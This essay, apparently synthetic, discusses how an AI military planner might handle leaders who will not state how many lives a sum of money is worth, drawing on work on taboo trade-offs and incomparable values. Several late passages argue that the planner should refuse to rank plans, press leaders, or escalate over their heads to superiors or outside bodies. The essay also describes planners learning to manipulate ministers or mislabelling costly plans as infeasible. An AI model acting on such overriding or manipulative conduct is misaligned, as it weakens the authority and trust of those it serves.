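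*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that delegating every kind of problem to a system requires nearly perfect agreement on values and complete trust in its judgement of the facts. It adds that the decision to delegate should depend on the system's reach, meaning the actions open to it. A medic's profile comes from choices between patients who are already wounded. A planner that can draft thousands of landings has a far wider reach than the medic, and the profile contains no evidence of how the medic would choose between plans that determine how many people are wounded.

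## Should an AI planner press leaders to state the number?

An AI planner that can compare plans without a stated weight can still ask for one. It could ask once and accept a refusal, or it could press by asking again, explaining the consequences of not answering, and refusing to rank plans until the leader answers. Pressing makes most sense when the planner will apply one answer to hundreds of decisions that the leader never sees. There is less reason to press over a single landing, because the leader can choose a plan directly.

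### An unstated rate still applies

*The Evil Deity* (Futility Closet, 2010) quotes an offer that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi used to put to his students. A deity will give society anything it wants, except something that saves lives. In return, the deity will pick 1,000 young people at random each year to die horribly. Almost all the students refused, shocked that anyone could ask. Calabresi then asked how this gift differed from the car, which was killing about 55,000 people a year.

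Cars differ from the deity's gift in that drivers accept some of the danger themselves, cars take people to hospital, and nobody picks the victims. But the students refuse the gift however good it is, and they still use cars. Similarly, a government that won't say what it would pay to avoid a death still trades money against lives at some rate, and nobody has asked whether that rate is acceptable.

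An unstated rate can also change from case to case without anyone noticing, as it did for the two teams designing a bomber. If two staffs planned landings on two beaches with different unstated rates, the soldiers on one beach would get less protection, although nobody had decided they deserved less.

Hidden rates also escape criticism. Francis (2002), in *Moral Principles and Legal Practice*, warns that when doctors ration care without admitting it, the secrecy may add deceit to an unjust decision. The legal scholar Philip Bobbitt, writing in Time during the COVID-19 pandemic, says a US constitutional principle requires the state to publicly justify its use of coercion. Conscription is coercion, so a conscript on the beach has a strong claim to know how the government weighed the risk.

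This supports a public statement, but a planner would normally ask for a private one. If a minister tells the planner in confidence that a death counts for $10m, the government's choices may become more consistent, but the soldiers still can't challenge them. Pressing leaders for the number helps with scrutiny only if someone outside the chain of command, such as a parliamentary committee, will see the answer.

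### Why a society might keep quiet

Calabresi and Bobbitt explained such silences in their 1978 book *Tragic Choices*. They studied decisions in which every possible rule offends a value the society holds dear. Their examples include kidney dialysis and wartime military service, according to *Gordon Tullock on avoiding difficult decisions about saving lives*, a post on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing In It about the economist Gordon Tullock's review of the book.

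Such cases involve two decisions. The first sets a quantity, such as how many dialysis machines to buy or how many people to draft, and the second determines who gets a machine or who is drafted. A society that calls life priceless cannot easily explain why it bought too few machines. So it may leave the choice of patients to a market, a lottery, an unaccountable agency or a panel of experts, and it can go on calling life priceless because nobody has announced an exception.

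The public commitment may do some good even if the government breaks it. A minister who can't say in public that a life isn't worth $20m has a reason to keep looking for a cheaper way to save it. Soldiers may also fight better for a state they believe would never put a price on their lives. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the attraction to moral absolutes is "perhaps even essential for social cohesion".

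That is only a suggestion, and publishing the value of a statistical life has not made American society break down. But publishing a price for the soldiers in next month's landing might do more harm.

The public can react badly to an explicit rule for rationing care. Bobbitt reports that in 2020, University Medical Center in Paterson, New Jersey, and Elmhurst Hospital in Queens each withdrew such a protocol once it became public.

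Yet Bobbitt did not conclude that hospitals should hide their rules. Without a protocol, each doctor has to decide alone, and doctors who do everything for the patient in front of them can produce gross inequalities. Bobbitt thinks moral societies tend to let one value give way for a time and then restore it, while less admirable ones resort to subterfuge and scapegoats. Subterfuge is also unlikely to last, because others will later learn from the records what people chose. It is even less likely to last with an AI planner, which can log every plan it considered.

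So one of the theory's originators describes concealment as something societies do, but mostly doesn't recommend it. The theory does give a planner a reason for tact. Tullock added a third decision, how to think about the other two afterwards. A planner needs to know which plan the minister wants, but it doesn't need to make the minister describe the choice as a purchase of lives.

### Is refusing to compare part of the commitment?

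The philosopher Joseph Raz gives a reason for silence that does not depend on public opinion. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, explains it with the example of a billionaire who offers someone $1m to end a friendship. A true friend refuses indignantly. Raz thinks this reaction expresses a belief about how friendship compares with money, and Chang reconstructs his argument by ruling out candidates for that belief.

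Raz concludes that only people who believe friendship and money are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good, are capable of friendship. A friend who believed the friendship was worth less than the money, or exactly as much, would show little regard for it. A friend who believed it was worth more would have to consider a new friendship for $99.99 a bargain, and friends don't think like that either.

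Fiske and Tetlock sum up the idea as "to compare is to destroy" and apply it to parents and citizens. In war, it would mean that merely pricing soldiers' lives makes a leader someone they cannot trust.

Chang finds this hard to believe. Someone who thinks a friendship is worth more than a dollar is still a friend, and most friends would presumably agree. If a person who has never wondered whether friendship and money are comparable decides on reflection that they are, it would be strange to conclude that their past friendships were never friendships. Being willing to sell a friend for a dollar would justify that conclusion, because it is a fact about how the person treats friends. Soldiers can likewise demand that a leader not sacrifice their lives for little gain, but it is hard to see why they should care about the leader's theory of value.

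Even if Raz is right, the argument counts against asking a minister how much money a death is worth, but not against asking which plan to use, because Raz distinguishes direct exchanges from indirect ones. Many people who would never take cash to end a friendship will move away from a friend for a better-paid job. Many would refuse any sum to let someone die, but would spend only a limited amount to rescue a sailor from a sunken submarine. Choosing plan B for the port over the safer but more expensive plan C resembles the submarine decision.

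Mentioning money can also anger people. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes a study in which people considered deals over Iran's nuclear programme. Those who saw the programme as sacred were angrier about a deal, and supported it less, when it included a payment of $40bn to Iran. A planner may get a worse answer from leaders if it starts with a price per death than if it starts with a map and three plans.

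### Choosing between plans that resist ranking

Suppose the minister can't rank B and C, and even a discount on C would not settle the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes several views of such cases. Raz would call the plans incomparable, while Chang would call them "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good.

Chang argues for this by changing C's cost in small steps. If C still led to 150 deaths but cost $100bn, it would be plainly worse than B, and so comparable with B. We can then lower the cost a little at a time until it is back to $9bn. Chang thinks that such a small change in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable, so B and C must be comparable too. Critics reply that this may be no better than arguing that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains we remove, one by one.

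The philosopher John Broome gives a simpler explanation in his chapter of *Value Incommensurability* (2022), edited by Andersson and Herlitz. He thinks these are only cases of vagueness. In a row of colours running from pure red to bluish purple, some are definitely redder than a reddish orange, some are definitely not, and some in between are borderline. Broome treats a vague term as a set of precise versions. A statement using the term is definitely true if it is true on all of them.

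Suppose the minister's rate is vague, but every reasonable way of making it precise falls between $10m and $25m per death. Plan A is then definitely worse than both B and C. Whether B is better than C has no definite answer, because B is better at rates below $20m and C is better at rates above it. The planner can report both facts without inventing an exact rate.

The three views differ on whether the minister can justify picking B. Under a strict standard, a justified choice must be at least as good as every alternative, and B may not be. The economist Amartya Sen has defended a weaker standard, which requires only that no alternative be better. Chang would allow either plan if the two are on a par, but thinks no choice between truly incomparable options can be objectively rational. C is not definitely better than B on any of the three views, so none of them gives the planner a reason to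 overrule the minister.

Freedom to pick either plan can be expensive, though. Suppose the minister drops C for B and a month later switches to a new version of C, which costs $9.5bn and still leads to 150 deaths. The minister could not rank the two plans at either switch, but the government ends up paying $500m more than it would have for the original C. A planner can prevent this without an exchange rate, by remembering the original C and pointing out that it was cheaper and no deadlier.

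### Responding to the reason for the silence

How a planner should ask depends on why the leader is silent, which the planner can only infer. Lichtenstein and colleagues tried to tell taboo from confusion with their scenarios, and a planner could roughly do the same by changing what it shows the leader. If the leader answers promptly once the table is clearer, the problem was probably confusion. If the leader compares deaths among soldiers and civilians but stops when a column for money appears, the problem is more likely the taboo.

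A leader who fears blame can usually choose a plan in private. The planner should propose two or three plans that differ in ways that matter, leave out the price per death, and ask the leader to choose. Pressing for the number would produce a damaging document and add little to the decision.

The planner should also show the consequences of delay. Fiske and Tetlock describe an experiment by Tetlock and Boettger in which participants acted as drug regulators. A banned drug would save 300, 600 or 900 people, but in some versions its side effects would kill 100 or 300 others. Participants who expected to answer publicly for the decision became much more interested in delaying it for a year, although the researchers had told them that a safer drug was very unlikely to appear in that time. For the port, the planner should list waiting as one of the plans and show its cost and deaths beside those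 of the others.

If the leader has a rate but wants to keep it from an enemy, the planner should ask for it as long as the leader can answer through a secure channel. The rejected plans need as much protection as the rate, because an enemy who learns that the government chose B over A and C can work out that it values a death at between $4m and $20m. A planner without the right clearance should send all the plans on the frontier to an officer who has it, and let that officer apply the rate.

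A leader who worries about courts needs to consult a lawyer before the planner asks for anything. Keeping a clumsy estimate out of the written record may be reasonable, but the planner must not help hide evidence that an attack was unlawful.

When a cabinet disagrees, the planner must not settle the dispute for it. Suppose one minister would pay $6m to avoid a death and wants plan B, while another would pay $30m and wants plan C. A planner that averaged the two rates would get $18m and select B, siding with the first minister while appearing neutral. It should instead decline to rank B against C, report that the ministers' values lead to different plans, and refer the choice to whoever has the authority to decide. It can still tell them that neither rate supports plan A.

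Fiske and Tetlock propose that divided groups make progress by "pluralizing", in which members work out and defend solutions based on each of the four ways of organising relationships. If the question were which units land first, a solution based on communal sharing might be to call for volunteers. Under rank the commander would decide, under equal treatment the units would draw lots, and under pricing those who went first would be paid a bonus. A minister who has had to defend all four may find it harder to call a colleague's solution monstrous. Fiske and Tetlock suspect that sceptics of the method are wrong, but they report no test of it, and a cabinet at war may not have time to use it.

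The hardest case is a leader who has no number to state. Fiske and Tetlock reject the inference that people who divide up scarce resources must be maximising something on a hidden scale. They argue that people often keep different parts of life separate and follow custom in each. If Fiske and Tetlock are right, a planner that keeps asking for the number may eventually get one, but the leader will have formed it during the conversation.

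An AI planner can sometimes ask even if the question may shape the answer. People form many of their opinions by answering questions, and a minister who must choose a plan will have to form some view. The planner should ask early, while the minister has time to reconsider, and present the plans in more than one order. If the answers change, the planner should report that and decline to rank the plans on which the answers differ. If the answers stay the same, it should record them as a decision about this port and ask again before applying them to another operation.

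An AI planner is justified in pressing a leader for a number, or at least for a limit on deaths, when the leader will not be there to make the individual decisions. A bombing campaign may involve thousands of decisions, and a weapons programme may fix hundreds of trade-offs before any minister sees a finished design. Someone will set the rate at which these decisions trade lives against other goals. The planner should tell the leader plainly that, without an instruction, it will be the planner's designers or junior staff. If the leader still refuses, the planner should refer the matter to whoever gave the leader authority over these decisions, or hand the individual decisions back to people.

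### The author of the value and the leader's alibi

An AI planner that fills in the missing number without telling the leader has itself decided how much a life is worth. It also helps the leader avoid responsibility, because a minister can say that the system recommended plan B and that nobody in government ever put a number on a life. Tetlock and Boettger also let some participants in the drug experiment pass the decision to an invented Agency for Cost Benefit Analysis. Participants who had to answer publicly for approving a drug with deadly side effects were eager to pass it on. An AI planner would give leaders an easy way to do the same.

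Politicians have an incentive to keep taboo trade-offs out of sight. Fiske and Tetlock point out that parties which expect to take turns in power may tacitly agree to leave these trade-offs to agencies and courts, where few people look. Congress set up a commission to close military bases because elected members find it hard to impose large losses on particular towns. Such a commission can make sensible decisions, and a committee can summon and question its members. An AI planner would be harder to question, because its weights may come from training that even its makers can't fully explain.

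In medicine, a value judgement can pass for a technical one. Francis reviews a book in which David Orentlicher, a doctor and lawyer, examines the claim that further treatment would be "futile". Sometimes the claim means that a drug cannot work, as with an antibiotic for a virus. Sometimes it means that the treatment would cost too much for what it might achieve. Patients and families can dispute a judgement about cost, but not if the doctor presents it as a fact about whether the treatment can work.

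A planner could do the same by marking plan C "not feasible" when it is merely expensive. The minister would then choose B without learning that another $5bn would avoid 250 deaths. An honest planner must distinguish impossible plans from ones that cost too much, even if the minister would rather not see the difference.

Orentlicher thinks society may have implicitly authorised some deception about rationing, drawing on the philosopher Sissela Bok's example of undercover policing. Francis answers that undercover policing arguably protects everyone, operates under strict rules and monitoring, and often deceives people who have done wrong. Rationing care seems to have none of these features. Hiding a trade-off from soldiers is no easier to justify, since they have done nothing wrong and the secrecy may mainly protect the minister.

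To be responsible for the decision, the minister must weigh lives against something, not just sign at the end. If the planner shows only B, the minister can accept or reject it but has not done that weighing. The planner should show at least one serious alternative and what would change its recommendation. It should also make clear which judgements came from the minister, which from the staff and which from the model.

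### Information or manipulation?

A planner could persuade a minister who hesitates over B with the kind of redescription that Tetlock studied, by saying that the $5bn saved will protect other soldiers. If engineers reward planners in training when ministers accept their advice, the planners may learn to do this without anyone intending it.

The description may also be true. Chang notes that money has little value in itself and stands for what it buys. Raz's claim concerns money that would go on things like cars and cruises. But if someone needs $1m for an operation to save their mother's life, comparing the money with a friendship means comparing her life with the friendship. In the same way, $5bn the government has set aside for armoured vehicles stands for the lives those vehicles would save. A planner that leaves this out would be hiding something important.

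Whether the planner should mention the vehicles depends on where the money would go. If the government would buy them only by choosing B, the planner should say so and give the number of lives they are likely to save. If the money would return to the general budget, the planner should not mention soldiers. It should give the same facts to a minister who already favours B as to one who favours C. A planner that brings up the vehicles only when it meets resistance is manipulating its principal, even if every sentence it writes is true.

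A safer practice is to give both descriptions together. The minister would read that B saves $5bn and leads to 250 more deaths than C, and also what the $5bn will buy. The minister may find the combination unpleasant and approval may take longer, but that is acceptable because consent then doesn't depend on the wording.

### What the record will show

Leaders can choose among plans without stating a price, but others can infer one from the record of their choice. Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, wrote during the pandemic that the state would not put a dollar figure on human life. Bobbitt called such claims misleading, because people do make these choices and others can calculate what they imply. Others can likewise calculate a price from a minister's choice of B.

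A planner should respond by keeping fuller records, so that people can judge the decision fairly. Without the plans that the minister saw, nobody could later tell whether the minister had decided carefully, or whether a mistake was the minister's or the advisers'. If the minister rejected C because it was too slow, the staff should record that reason at the time. Otherwise critics will wrongly infer that the reason was money, and they won't believe an explanation that first appears after the landing.

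### Whose rate counts?

The political leader has the best claim to decide how much money and strategic gain to give up to save lives, because voters or a parliament can remove the leader. A commander's rate for that trade-off counts only within the authority the leader has delegated. If a minister has set a limit of 500 expected deaths and a general asks for plan A, which is expected to cause 900, the planner should refer the disagreement upward, even if the general is in a hurry.

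Voters are entitled to a say in the general policy, but their survey answers depend too much on the wording of the question to be used for choosing a plan. The people who may die are entitled to a say for a different reason, which is that their own lives are at risk. Calabresi's students were deciding partly for themselves, because they might have been among the deity's victims. Ministers who order a landing seldom take part in it, and the civilians in the port can't vote in the country attacking it.

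A total death count can hide who bears the danger. *Guido Calabresi and American Legal Theory* (Hackney, 2014) quotes Calabresi's view that a great increase in years of life for the very rich is not a gain if it comes from brutalising the very poor and shortening their lives, even if the total rises. Suppose that bombing the docks before the landing would spare 200 soldiers and kill 150 more civilians. Expected deaths under plan B would fall from 400 to 350, and a planner that weighted every death equally would recommend the bombing. But the bombing would shift danger from the attacking army to people who never agreed to bear it. The planner should show expected deaths for each group and leave the leader responsible for shifting them from one group to another.

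The law settles some of these questions regardless of what anyone prefers. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, so no exchange rate can make such an attack acceptable. It also requires proportionality and, when several targets offer a similar advantage, requires attackers to choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts the ban on attacking civilians and the proportionality rule as binding.

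A planner should apply the laws of war before it assigns weights to outcomes. Proportionality compares civilian deaths with military advantage, so saving money does not by itself excuse those deaths. Armies consider cost, though, when they decide which precautions are feasible. The law gives much less guidance on how much a state must spend to protect its own soldiers. It also doesn't set a number of civilian deaths that counts as "excessive", so a planner that rejects a strike because it would kill 12 civilians should not call 12 the legal limit. In a close case, the planner should give its estimate of civilian deaths, with the uncertainty, to a commander and a military lawyer.

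If a plan is clearly unlawful, the planner should refuse to rank it and report it to a higher authority. When the request comes from the head of government, there may be no higher authority inside the chain of command. So the people who set up the planner have to decide beforehand who else it should tell, such as the military's chief lawyer or a parliamentary committee, because a planner can't sensibly choose its own overseer in the middle of a war.
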